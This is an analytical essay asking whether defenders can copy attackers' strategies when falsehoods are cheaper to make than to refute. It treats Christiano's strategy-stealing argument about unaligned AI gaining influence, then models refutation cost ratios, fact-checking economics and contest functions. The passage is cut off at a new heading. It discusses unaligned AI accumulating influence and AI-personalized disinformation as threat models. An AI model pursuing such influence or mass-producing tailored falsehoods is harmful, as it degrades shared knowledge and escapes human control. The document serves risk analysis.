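# Cheap Falsehoods, Costly Refutations: Can Defenders Copy Attackers' Strategies in Information Contests?

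## Strategy-stealing and the argument that cheap falsehoods defeat it

Strategy-stealing is an argument from the mathematics of games. It shows that one player can do at least as well as another, without working out how either should play, because any plan open to the second player is also open to the first. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have used it to reason about power. If a small group, or a few AI systems with goals of their own, finds a good way to gain influence over the future, everyone else can presumably use it too, so each group should keep roughly the share it started with. The argument is fairly convincing for money. Contests over what people believe are a harder case, because one side may be able to make false claims with almost no effort while the other must work hard to refute them.

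### From board games to shares of power

The first such proof was about the board game Hex. Two players take turns colouring hexagons. Red wins by connecting the top of the board to the bottom, Blue wins by connecting left to right, and exactly one of them always succeeds. The mathematician John Nash saw that the first player must have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could then colour any hexagon, pretend to be the second player, and follow the same strategy. An extra hexagon is never a disadvantage, so the first player would also be guaranteed to win, which is impossible because only one player can win.

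The proof relies on the game's symmetry and the fact that an extra move never hurts a player, but it doesn't show the first player where to move. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) proves that finding a best first move is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of games that includes Hex. This means the task is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, so a player may know that a winning strategy exists and still have no practical way to find it.

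Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* uses symmetry in a similar way for contests among many players. In a unit-sum game, each of $n$ players chooses an action, and the rules divide a total of 1 among them. The division may also depend on a fact that none of the players knows. A game is symmetric if the division doesn't depend on who the players are, so swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares. Taylor proves that in such a game, a coalition of at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for any whole number $k$ greater than 1, can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$ if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. This holds whatever the unknown fact is.

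To prove this, suppose $k = 100$, so that the coalition has 99 players for every one on the other side. The coalition splits into 99 sub-coalitions, each the size of the opposition, and each picks its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the opponents. The rules do not distinguish between these 100 groups, so each expects one hundredth of the total, and the coalition expects 99 hundredths. The sub-coalitions need not coordinate with one another, so a large coalition does not have to be better organised than a small one.

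This guarantees only that the majority can keep its share. A reader commenting under the post added that the bound cannot be improved, because in some games a coalition of almost two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total. A coalition needs two thirds of the players to field two full copies of its opponent. Taylor herself raised a difficulty with copying. Which action gains resources depends on an agent's location and surroundings, so the majority would have to copy a way of "turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy". She left open how anyone would work that out from a rival's behaviour.

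Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied the theorem to AI. Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones people want it to have, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans as a whole keep 99%. The proportional-share argument is that those who can copy a rival's strategies will end up with influence in proportion to their starting resources. It depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one with which to "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible when its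 holder can decide later what to use it for. The assumption requires flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. A rival with a settled goal can start on it at once, and people can keep pace only by gathering resources that would serve many goals.

The name "strategy-stealing" is slightly misleading. Christiano explained in the comments that he pictures people using whatever procedure the AI used to find its strategy, rather than watching the AI and copying its moves. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested "strategy matching" as a better term, but the old one has stuck.

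Money is the easy case for strategy-stealing because a trading strategy that earns a profit for an AI system earns the same profit for a group of humans, and the owner can keep the money until a use for it comes along. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on the same idea, illustrates this with investment firms. If two firms start with 50 dollars each, and one triples its money every year while the other doubles it, the faster firm has 88% of their combined wealth after five years and 98% after ten. A lasting difference in growth soon outweighs the initial split, but a firm can avoid falling behind by copying its rival. A hedge fund that has lost 100,000 dollars of its million to a rival can split into nine funds of 100,000 dollars, have each do what the rival does, and expect to keep 90% of the total. The essay also notes that this can fail because the fund may never find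 out what the rival is doing, or may lack the engineers to copy it.

Other kinds of influence are harder to copy. A majority can gain an advantage over a minority by working mainly with people who share its values, which the minority cannot do in return. In a parliament with obscure rules, a procedural manoeuvre may favour one set of values and have no equivalent for any other. A group might then need the option of setting up a different parliament, though Christiano was unsure whether even that would restore the symmetry.

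Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to serve as a working approximation. He listed eleven ways it can fail, two of which concern persuasion. The one that worried him most is the alignment problem itself: if people can build capable AI but cannot choose its goals, building it helps only those who happen to like the goals it ends up with. Another is that 1% of the agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% have no way to copy that. Or people may have other things to spend on. If an AI with 1% of resources puts them all into long-run influence while humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with pointing out two of the failures, was less comfortable with the approximation. He thought it unjustified to assume by default that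 people could copy successfully, without a detailed account of how they would do it.

### Why beliefs are unlike money

The hedge fund keeps its money in accounts that the rival cannot touch, but people form their beliefs from a shared epistemic environment of claims, sources and habits of trust. Anyone who adds to this environment changes it for everybody. Economists call a good, such as clean air, non-excludable when nobody can keep its benefits from people who did not pay for it. A trustworthy information environment is non-excludable, and the harm from damaging it is shared just as widely.

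Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom gave credibility to the comparison between knowledge and natural resources by treating knowledge as a commons, a resource that a community holds and maintains together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains their view that although reading an article does not use it up, the labour of curating knowledge and tracking where it came from does run out. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) extends the comparison to trust. The total amount of misinformation in circulation affects everyone, heavy consumption of unreliable material wears trust down, and trust does not automatically grow back. The paper presents this as its own structural analogy, which gives a reason to expect depletion but does not measure how fast it happens.

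The economics working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a related formal model. It assumes that a successful decision combines general knowledge, which the whole community shares, with knowledge of one's own circumstances. Each is worth more when there is more of the other, so even a person who understands their own situation perfectly suffers when general knowledge is poor. Learning also benefits others in the model, because the effort that teaches someone about their own case adds a faint public signal. The paper is about how AI changes people's incentive to learn, not about deliberate deception, but the dependence on a shared input is the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists democratic government, science and markets among the things that rest on such shared foundations. AI systems now draw on this shared knowledge too,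 and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that they may contaminate the sources from which they and their users learn.

This is a problem for the model in which 99 groups hold 99 shares. If the one remaining group fills search results with fabricated medical advice, members of the other 99 read the same results, because they have no separate 99% of the environment to use instead. A group can restrict itself to sources it has vetted, though this has drawbacks, and its members will still share elections, hospitals and markets with people who have not done so.

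Corrections are also difficult to fund, because a group that pays for a careful one bears the whole cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Each group therefore has a reason to leave the work to another. Taylor's sub-coalitions could act independently without loss, but groups that independently maintain a shared stock of knowledge will tend to spend too little on it.

The total is also not fixed, as it would be in a unit-sum game, where whatever one player loses, other players gain. Someone who only wants people confused can succeed by making everyone's beliefs worse, without gaining an audience or a reputation. Taylor's theorem does not cover such a contest.

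### The argument in six premises

The argument that cheap falsehoods defeat strategy-stealing concerns a contest between an attacker, who gains from false belief or confusion, and a defender, who wants people to hold accurate beliefs.

1. Groups keep influence in proportion to their resources only if they can copy one another's strategies at similar cost.
2. A falsehood costs much less to make than to refute.
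3. AI widens that gap, or at least leaves it open.
4. False claims persuade people about as well as true ones.
5. Defenders cannot adopt the attacker's method without defeating their own aim.
6. Defenders have no cheaper defence.

Therefore a proportional share of resources does not secure a proportional say over what people believe.

The argument concludes that the humans in Christiano's example could keep 99% of the world's money, by copying every profitable thing the AI does, and still have much less than 99% of the influence over what the population believes. This is a narrower claim than a prediction that liars win. How much less influence the humans would have depends on the size of the gap in cost and the size of the majority, and the premises specify neither.

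Premise 1 comes from Taylor's proof, which treats sub-coalitions as equivalent to the opposition because they can take the same actions on the same terms. If an action requires ten times as many resources from one group as from another of equal size, the first group cannot take it as often, and the two groups are no longer equivalent.

In premise 2, "refute" means more than "verify". A defender who has privately verified that a claim is false still has to show other people that it is. The popular version of the premise is Brandolini's law, a 2013 adage that refuting a falsehood takes an order of magnitude more effort than producing it. Premise 3 concerns AI's effect on both producing and refuting falsehoods. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, observes that generative AI has lowered the cost of false content and raised the scale at which people can produce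 it, mainly because no person has to supervise the work. The gap in effort stays open only if AI reduces the effort of refutation by less than it reduces the effort of fabrication.

Premise 4 is that the truth advantage is small or absent. The truth advantage is the extra persuasive effect a true claim has over a false one argued with the same skill and effort. If it were large, defenders might keep their influence while answering only a fraction of the falsehoods in circulation.

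Belief differs most from money at premise 5. A copied trading strategy serves the copier as well as it served the original trader. The ninety-nine groups could likewise copy the attacker exactly and publish their own fabrications, but this would leave the population with more false beliefs than before. That outcome suits an attacker who benefits from confusion, and it is exactly what the defender set out to prevent. The defender has a fixed aim, which is for people to end up believing what is true, rather than seeking flexible influence in Christiano's sense, to use later for whatever seems best.

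Premise 6 has the widest scope, since it holds only if every alternative to refutation also takes too many resources. Refuting claims one at a time is only one of many things a defender might do. Christiano himself remarked that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. One such method within the defender's means would defeat the argument, even if the other five premises were true.

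## Why refuting a falsehood usually costs more than making one

Brandolini's law comes from a January 2013 tweet by Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who wrote that the energy needed to refute bullshit "is an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it". He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* when he watched a television programme featuring the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845. He said his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while he needed "long and dry dissertations" to show that it was incomplete. Philip Williamson, an environmental scientist, described Brandolini's version in *Nature* in 2016. He wanted his colleagues to answer falsehoods online despite the effort involved, according to Climate Home News' *Climate scientists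 urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’*.

Brandolini had measured nothing. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and in his tweet it was a figure of speech. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law*, a practical guide to the adage, treats it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version that fits more cases: bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Premise 2 needs more than that, because a gap of 10% would hardly trouble a large majority. The quantity that matters is the cost ratio, $k$, which is the cost of refuting one falsehood divided by the cost of producing one. (It has nothing to do with the $k$ in Taylor's theorem.)

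Jeff Yates, a disinformation journalist at Radio-Canada, once checked a popular YouTube video in which a pineapple importer made a string of claims about Covid-19. By his account, the video took 15 minutes to make and the check took him three days, because he had to telephone experts, transcribe the interviews and write something readable. Assuming eight-hour days, the ratio $k$ is about 96. Yates told the story because it exasperated him, so it is a poor guide to the average. But the three days cover only the work up to publication, before anyone who believed the video had read his article.

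### Lies, mistakes and bullshit

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech meant to persuade by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, cares what the truth is and tries to hide it. Both differ from someone who tries to get a thing right and makes a mistake.

Honest mistakes, lies and bullshit take different amounts of effort to produce. An honest mistake can follow months of research, though the person who made it will often welcome a correction. A liar has to know roughly what the truth is to steer people away from it, and has to keep the lie consistent with whatever the audience can check. A forged invoice, for example, needs the right letterhead and a plausible date. A bullshitter does none of this work. Someone can remark that the mayor is "on the take" without researching the claim or forging evidence, and will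 never run short of material, because there are far more ways for a statement to be false than to be true.

A single falsehood can pass through all these forms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a fraudulent paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The paper took a research project to produce, and he eventually lost his medical licence over it. Everyone who has repeated the claim since then was spared that work, and some repeated it sincerely while others did so without caring whether it was true. The effort behind a falsehood that spreads is therefore mostly the effort of repeating it.

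### The six steps of a refutation

Suppose someone in the fictional town of Eastmere posts: "Since the council changed the disinfectant in our tap water, children's asthma admissions at the hospital have doubled." The author has no idea whether this is true and wrote the post in two minutes.

Somebody at the hospital has to notice the false post. It went to a private group for local parents, and a nurse hears of it from a patient four days later. The effort needed to notice a falsehood depends on how many places a defender must watch, how many of them are closed to outsiders, and how many languages people use in them. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that false claims often begin in one language and reach others through translation. Watching takes effort even in weeks when nothing turns up.

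The hospital must then decide whether to answer the post. A public denial would carry the rumour to thousands of households that had never heard it, but silence might leave parents afraid of the tap water. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, faced such choices when it checked posts for Facebook. It gave priority to claims with the most potential for specific harm, such as bad advice on how to help someone who has been stabbed (Full Fact, 2019). Both the harm a post could do and the work needed to check it are hard to estimate. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), volunteers and paid online workers rated the difficulty of each check just before giving their verdicts, and they were bad at it. A fact-checking team that hopes to save money by taking the easy claims first may therefore not be able to identify them.

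Finding evidence usually takes the most time. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) said they first looked for an earlier check of the same claim, then gathered documents and, for broader claims, consulted experts. They seldom thought one source was enough, and they had to watch for supposed experts who hide their true position. One sentence may also contain several claims. In interviews for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), staff who check articles before publication said that a line usually contains more than one fact. The Eastmere post claims that the disinfectant changed, that admissions doubled, and that the change caused the increase. If the records show 31 admissions in the three months before the change and 33 in the three months after, then admissions did not double.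 But an honest hospital will have to admit that these figures can't rule out a small effect of the disinfectant, because that would take data on far more children than Eastmere has.

Meanwhile, the person who posted the claim can ask why the hospital won't release its files. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of biased techniques in news writing, links this tactic to Brandolini's law. In its account, disproving a claim takes so much work that the claimant can pretend to have done their part and leave everyone else to prove them wrong.

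The fourth cost is writing the explanation. The usual advice is to explain both why the claim is false and what is true instead, so refuting an 18-word sentence takes several paragraphs on admissions and water treatment. These have to be clear enough for a tired parent to follow, and the hospital's lawyers then review them.

Fifth, the hospital has to reach the parents who saw the post, and it has no list of them. Whoever wrote the post could settle for any audience. Even a platform's own fact-checking partners can lack data on how many people they reach. CJR's *Facebook’s fact-checking program falls short* (2019) reported that Facebook had not disclosed how many users saw Full Fact's checks, or how many clicked through to one from a false story.

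Last, the parents have to believe the answer, which comes from an institution with an obvious interest in giving it. This step takes little effort if they already trust the institution. LSE's *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media* (2017) summarises research suggesting that a body such as the US Centers for Disease Control may need only a single post to correct a health rumour, and it advises ordinary users to respond with links to expert sources. One post may be enough because the organisation has already earned its credibility, but nobody counts that earlier work as part of the effort of the correction.

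The hospital does most of this spending before it knows whether anyone believed the rumour. Sara Russo makes the point more generally in *Cognitive Warfare Is Cheap—and That’s the Problem* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which is about states and other actors who try to wear down an opponent's institutions. She argues that a claim can succeed without persuading anyone, since the target still pays for reviews, legal opinions, coordination and public reassurance. Her essay contains no measurements, but if she is right, deciding what to answer matters more than any later step. She recommends leaving many provocations unanswered.

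### Corrections that only partly work

A falsehood may still affect how people think after a correction has reached and convinced them. Psychologists call this continued influence. In the usual laboratory test, participants read a story that gives a false cause for an event such as a fire, and later read that the cause was wrong. Many can recall the correction but still rely on the false cause when they answer questions about what happened. One explanation is that the correction leaves the event unexplained, which is why debunkers try to supply the real cause. The Eastmere hospital often can't. A parent whose child had an attack in April wants to know what set it off, and hearing that it wasn't the water doesn't tell them.

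The MMR claim shows how long a falsehood can last. It had been refuted repeatedly for years when Donald Trump said in a Republican presidential debate in September 2015 that a child had become autistic after a vaccination. *Countering False Beliefs* (2017), a review of research on correcting scientific misinformation, cites the episode as an example of how misinformation may become permanent. This is an extreme case, and the refutations may still have changed some people's minds even though others kept the belief.

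Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average, at least for science. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier experiments, against Butler and colleagues, who were more optimistic about corrections. The meta-analysis combined several lines of research, including work on belief updating, debunking and continued influence, so its average may not describe any one kind of correction. The dispute matters for $k$ because if a check changes the minds of only half the people who read it, the cost per corrected belief is twice the newsroom's labor cost per reader.

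### Many weak claims at once

Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who directed the US National Center for Science Education, named the Gish gallop after Duane Gish, a creationist who toured the country debating biologists. Her *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994) described a format in which the creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour, making more false statements than any opponent could answer. The scientists had only a few minutes to separate the half-truths from the lies and find the evidence against each (Scientific American, 2024).

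One of Scott's examples shows why each answer takes so long. In one sentence, the creationist mentions that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould was talking about the speed of evolution and did not doubt that it happened. To respond, the biologist must explain what Gould meant, why a claim about rate is different from a claim about occurrence, and why a scientist's fame does not settle the question.

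If, for example, a speaker makes 30 false claims in 45 minutes and each takes five minutes to answer, an opponent with the same 45 minutes can answer nine. Coverage, the fraction of the falsehoods in circulation that defenders have the resources to refute, is 30%. The other 21 claims go unanswered even though both speakers have equal resources, as strategy-stealing requires. Scott thought that listeners then focus on the unanswered claims. They grant that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, then say "YEAH, BUT" and ask why nobody dealt with polonium halos. She based this on long experience on one side of the dispute, not on a survey of audiences, but the shortage of time doesn't depend on how listeners react.

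### What checking cost before AI tools

Hassan and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a professional fact-check took from less than an hour to a few days, depending on the complexity of the claim. The organiser of an early project that recruited readers to help with checking told the European Journalism Observatory that each quotation still took the editors up to two days. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, the volunteers' checking times fell into two clusters, so an average would describe few actual checks. The times probably split this way because common sense is enough for some claims, such as one about a shark on a Houston freeway, while others need a proper investigation.

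Figures for how much a fact-check costs are rarer than figures for how long it takes. Poynter (2019), the journalism institute that houses the International Fact-Checking Network, reported that Full Fact had received $171,800 for checking 96 pieces of Facebook content since January of that year. That is about $1,790 per piece, though the work may have cost Full Fact more or less than it received.

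Fact-checks also arrive late. First Draft's *Recent research reveals false rumours really do travel faster and further* describes two projects from the mid-2010s. One found a typical lag of about 13 hours between misinformation and its fact-check. The other followed rumours on Twitter and found that true ones were often settled within two hours, while false ones took closer to 14. Part of that difference may be that a single official announcement can confirm a true rumour, while no comparable event settles a false one.

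The share of falsehoods that nobody checks is harder to establish, because it requires counting all the falsehoods in circulation. Researchers can count the fact-checkers, though, and there are few of them. A survey of 42 fact-checking outlets in Poynter (2018) found that they had 229 employees between them and that 62% had run on less than $100,000 in 2017. Full Fact's 96 checks average about four a week.

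The number of fact-checking projects has recently been falling. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide on 1 June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Only ten opened in 2025, and more than 30 stopped publishing. The *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), from Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network, found that 76% of organisations considered their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Payments from Meta, Facebook's owner, had fallen from an average of 45.5% of their revenue in 2024 to 34.3%. With so few projects, fact-checkers must be covering only a very small share of all false claims. They could cover a much larger share of the claims that large audiences see, since most falsehoods convince hardly anyone and need no answer.

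None of these figures measures $k$, because they give the time taken to refute a falsehood but not the time taken to make it. A proposal by Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, has the same gap. They suggest recording the defender's time to confirm the facts, personnel-hours per incident, number of approval layers, and delay between detecting a campaign and issuing a joint public statement. These measures are sensible, and an organisation could start recording them now. But Rushing, Hersch and Xu apply them only to a fictional country, with no data, and assume that the attacker's costs are low.

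### Where the asymmetry shrinks or reverses

How hard a claim is to refute depends largely on its logical form. "No woman has ever won the Nobel Prize in Physics" is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it, and "Marie Curie, 1903" is shorter than the claim itself. "Somewhere there is a document that proves the election was stolen" asserts that something exists, and no search, however long, can show that it doesn't. Mathematical proofs are like universal claims in this respect. A proof must be right at every step, so a referee who finds one invalid step has refuted an argument that may have taken its author months.

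Research on eating habits is a less clear case. Brian Wansink, an American researcher, spent decades building a body of work, and critics took far less time to find numerous elementary errors in it. If refutation required only verification, $k$ would be well below one. But the critics also had to persuade institutions to act on the errors, and his conclusions had already entered popular advice about food.

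A forgery is easy to expose when the original is available. After edited images appeared to show Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, wearing a skirt at a Remembrance ceremony, Full Fact could point to photographs of him in trousers. Altering the images may well have taken longer than finding the originals. Fact-checkers would have no original to compare with a fabricated recording of a private conversation.

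Questioning can also shift more of the work onto the person telling the falsehood. Someone defending an invented story must answer each question with a new invention that fits all the earlier ones, while asking takes a few seconds. Scott refused formal debates but was happy to meet creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt to ask what else ought to be true if their account were right. She also proposed a debate on a limited number of topics, in which a speaker would have ten minutes on one topic, followed by a five-minute rebuttal and a two-minute reply. The Institute for Creation Research, where Gish worked, refused this format whenever anyone offered it. These methods depend on the opponent having to stay and answer. Someone posting anonymously can change the subject, and in the scenario that Rushing and colleagues invented, the attackers respond to a debunking by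 switching from "it happened" to "they are covering it up".

Defenders save the most work when a falsehood is repeated, because one refutation can answer many copies. If a check takes two working days and the same false post appears 1,000 times, the checking takes about a minute per copy, plus the time needed to recognise the copy and attach the answer. Facebook told Full Fact in 2019 that it was working on matching identical content and detecting similar content for this purpose. Defenders need some care when reusing a check, because, as *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* notes, a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week. They must also judge whether a reworded claim is still the same claim, which is one place where AI might change the amount of work for both sides.

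Brandolini's law therefore fits claims like the one about Eastmere's water. They are new, they allege a hidden cause or the existence of something nobody can produce, the evidence against them is in scattered or private records, and the audience has reason to distrust the people best placed to reply. For these claims, a $k$ of ten seems low. The law fits badly when a claim is specific and public, or repeats one that somebody has already checked, and $k$ can then drop below one. A careless bullshitter produces both kinds, and defenders can ignore much of the output. A deliberate attacker can choose which kind to make, so an average over all the falsehoods in circulation would probably understate the effort needed to answer one.

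## How a cost ratio changes each group's share of influence

How much harm a given cost ratio does depends on what each side spends. Let the attacker's budget be $A$ and the defender's be $D$, both measured in units of the cost of one falsehood. The attacker can make $A$ falsehoods. Each refutation costs $k$, so the defender can afford $D/k$ of them, and

$$\text{coverage} = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{kA}\right).$$

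The cap is 1 because a defender can't answer more falsehoods than exist. All the budgets and prices below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Equal groups and large majorities

Suppose an attacker spends 1,000 dollars on posts that cost one dollar each. At $k = 10$, a refutation costs ten dollars, so a defender with the same 1,000 dollars can answer 100 of the 1,000 posts, which is 10% coverage.

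If the defenders hold 99% of all resources, as in Christiano's example, they have 99,000 dollars. Answering every post costs 10,000 dollars, about a tenth of that. At $k = 1{,}000$, though, each refutation costs as much as the attacker's whole campaign, so the defenders can pay for only 99 refutations, enough to answer 9.9% of the posts.

The majority can end up in the same position without any change in $k$ if it spends most of its resources on other things. If it commits 1% of its resources against an attacker who commits everything, it has 990 dollars to spend on refutations. At $k = 10$ that buys 99 refutations, and coverage is again 9.9%.

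The strategy-stealing assumption concerns a group similar in size to the attacker, and any $k$ above 1 breaks it for such a group. Even at $k = 2$, half of the falsehoods go unanswered. A majority can answer every falsehood until $k$ exceeds $D/A$, its advantage in committed resources. That advantage is 99 to 1 for a majority with 99% of the resources, but only 9 to 1 with 90% and 1.5 to 1 with 60%. A cost ratio of ten therefore leaves gaps in the defences of a 90% majority that spends everything it has. Christiano's figure of 99%, which was also an illustration, favours the defender.

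### When refutations compete for attention

The coverage formula counts a falsehood as defeated once it has been answered. It may be more realistic to model refutations and falsehoods as competing for the same readers' attention, with each side gaining a larger share by spending more.

Economists describe such competitions with a contest success function, a rule that converts each contestant's investment into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Gordon Tullock proposed one such function in 1980 while studying rent-seeking, in which people spend money competing for a privilege, such as a licence, instead of producing anything. If two contestants invest $x$ and $y$, the first contestant's chance or share is $x/(x+y)$. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) calls Tullock's form and its generalisations by far the most popular when the number of contestants is finite.

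In an information contest, a dollar goes $k$ times further for the attacker, so

$$\text{truth's share of attention} = \frac{D}{D + kA}.$$

The two formulas give these results:

| Who is defending | $D/A$ | $k$ | Coverage | Truth's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group | 1 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 99% majority, all resources | 99 | 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 99% majority, all resources | 99 | 99 | 100% | 50% |
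| 99% majority, all resources | 99 | 1,000 | 9.9% | 9% |
| 99% majority, 1% of resources | 0.99 | 10 | 9.9% | 9% |

The formulas nearly agree when the defender is badly outmatched. They differ most around the break-even point, where $k$ equals $D/A$ and the defender answers everything but holds only half of the attention. This qualifies the result that a 99% majority can deal with $k = 10$ using a tenth of its resources. Spending only that tenth gets the majority 50% of the attention. Spending all 99,000 dollars gets it 91%, which is still less than the 99% predicted by the proportional-share argument. An attacker with a cost ratio of ten does as well as a group ten times its size would do on equal terms.

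A majority can therefore "lose" by getting less than its proportional share of attention, which happens whenever $k$ is above 1, or by getting less than half of all attention, which happens only when $k$ exceeds its advantage in committed resources.

Applied to attention, Tullock's function assumes that each additional dollar has a smaller effect than the one before and that rewards are partial, so the side that spends less still gets something. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, recommends the function for market competition and investment in cybersecurity, where partial rewards make sense. The survey's main subject is the Colonel Blotto game, in which whoever sends more troops to a battlefield takes all of it. If attention worked like that, the 99% majority would get all the attention at $k = 10$ and none at $k = 1{,}000$.

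*Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) defines the general Tullock contest as one that raises each investment to a power $r$ before comparing them. The formula above sets $r = 1$. With $r = 2$, the 99% majority facing $k = 10$ gets 99% of the attention, which happens to be its proportional share. With $r = 0.5$ it gets 76%. The break-even point doesn't move, because two equal numbers raised to the same power are still equal. So $k$ and the budgets determine which side is stronger, and $r$ affects only how much that side wins by.

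A truth advantage would enter the formula in the same place as $k$. If a dollar spent arguing for a true claim influenced people twice as much as a dollar spent with equal skill on a false one, a cost ratio of ten would have the same effect as a ratio of five. The formula divides a fixed total of influence, so it doesn't cover an attacker who only wants to cause confusion.

### What happens when both sides spend more

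In both formulas, doubling $A$ and $D$ together leaves the result unchanged, but real conflicts don't always work this way. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to this balance when both sides invest more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the balance between attack and defence can change with the level of spending. Earlier writers on war had usually treated it as a single number. If three million dollars of attack just overcomes one million dollars of defence, they would call the balance 3:1, which implies that six million just overcomes two. To allow for changes with scale, Garfinkel and Dafoe defined a measure that divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker some chosen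 degree of success. A higher number means an easier attack. In the contest formula, if success means getting half of the attention, this measure equals $k$ however much the two sides spend. Using one cost ratio to describe an information contest therefore assumes that scale doesn't matter.

Their model of software vulnerabilities shows how scale can matter. A system contains $N$ flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, each finding more flaws with more effort, and an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed. When the attacker has found $A$ of them and the defender $D$, with neither number above $N$, the attacker expects to have

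$$A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

usable flaws. Take a system with ten. If each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. But if each finds nine the number is back to 0.9, and when each finds all ten it is zero. More spending on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, who eventually runs out of flaws to fix.

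Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The defender spreads troops along a border because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. In one example, there are ten possible points of attack, and attackers must outnumber defenders two to one at a point to break through there. If each side has two units, 1.2 units get through, but if each side has five, none do. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their forces over more of the coast. Fact-checkers have a similar difficulty covering different languages and private groups.

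The defender benefits from growth on both sides if four conditions all hold. Full defence of any one point must stop nearly all attacks there. The defender must be able to defend every point fully, given enough money. At lower spending, gaps must remain for the attacker to exploit. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could form a complete wall around a target. In a simple model where every incoming missile faces two interceptors, each with a 50% chance of hitting it, a quarter get through. If both sides double their forces, so that 200 missiles arrive instead of 100, the number that get through rises from 25 to 50.

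Falsehoods look more like missiles than software flaws, because there is no fixed list of them. An attacker can replace a refuted claim with a new one. If both sides' budgets grow tenfold and $k$ stays at ten, equal groups still have 10% coverage, but the number of unanswered falsehoods rises from 900 to 9,000. The first condition is doubtful too, since people often keep relying on a false claim after reading the correction. So there is no general reason to expect more spending on both sides to eventually favour the defender in information contests. That could change if something other than the attacker's budget limited the number of falsehoods that matter.

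### Only the falsehoods that people see

People's attention may be such a limit. A falsehood that nobody reads needs no refutation, and readers have only so many hours.

Suppose that 20 of the attacker's 1,000 posts reach an audience large enough to worry about. At $k = 1{,}000$, answering all the posts would cost a million dollars, about ten times what the 99% majority has. Answering only the 20 would cost 20,000 dollars, about a fifth of its resources. The attacker has in effect paid 50 dollars for each post that found an audience, so the cost ratio for those posts is 20 rather than 1,000. In general, if only a fraction $s$ of the falsehoods find an audience, the defender can replace $k$ with $sk$ in the coverage formula. The majority can then afford to answer every widely read falsehood, but a group with the same resources as the attacker still can't, because its 1,000 dollars would pay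 for one refutation and leave the other 19 falsehoods unanswered.

The saving depends on the defender knowing which 20 posts to answer. These posts may look just like the other 980 until they spread, and by then the answer is late and the defender has also had to monitor all 1,000. The 20 posts spread because they interested people, so they may be harder than average to refute convincingly, and the attacker now knows what to write more of.

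An attacker can also raise $s$. Instead of publishing 1,000 posts, it can send 1,000 people a private message each, written around that person's worries. Total attention is no larger than before, but people now see every falsehood, and each refutation reaches only one reader. The cost ratio goes back to 1,000. Writing messages one at a time used to be impractical for large audiences, but AI may change that.

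Posts that few people read can still do harm in large numbers. A hundred worthless articles about a medicine might have only a handful of readers each and still push a reliable article onto the second page of search results. A defender who refuted the articles that had readers would not address this harm.

Limited attention also makes checking harder. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2020) models how a rumour and a true message spread among people who divide their time between communicating, checking what they hear and leisure. The more time they spend on messages, the less free time they have and the harder it is to spare another hour for checking. In this model, more communication spreads both messages equally, but it favours the rumour when busy people check less as a result.

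### One refutation can serve everyone

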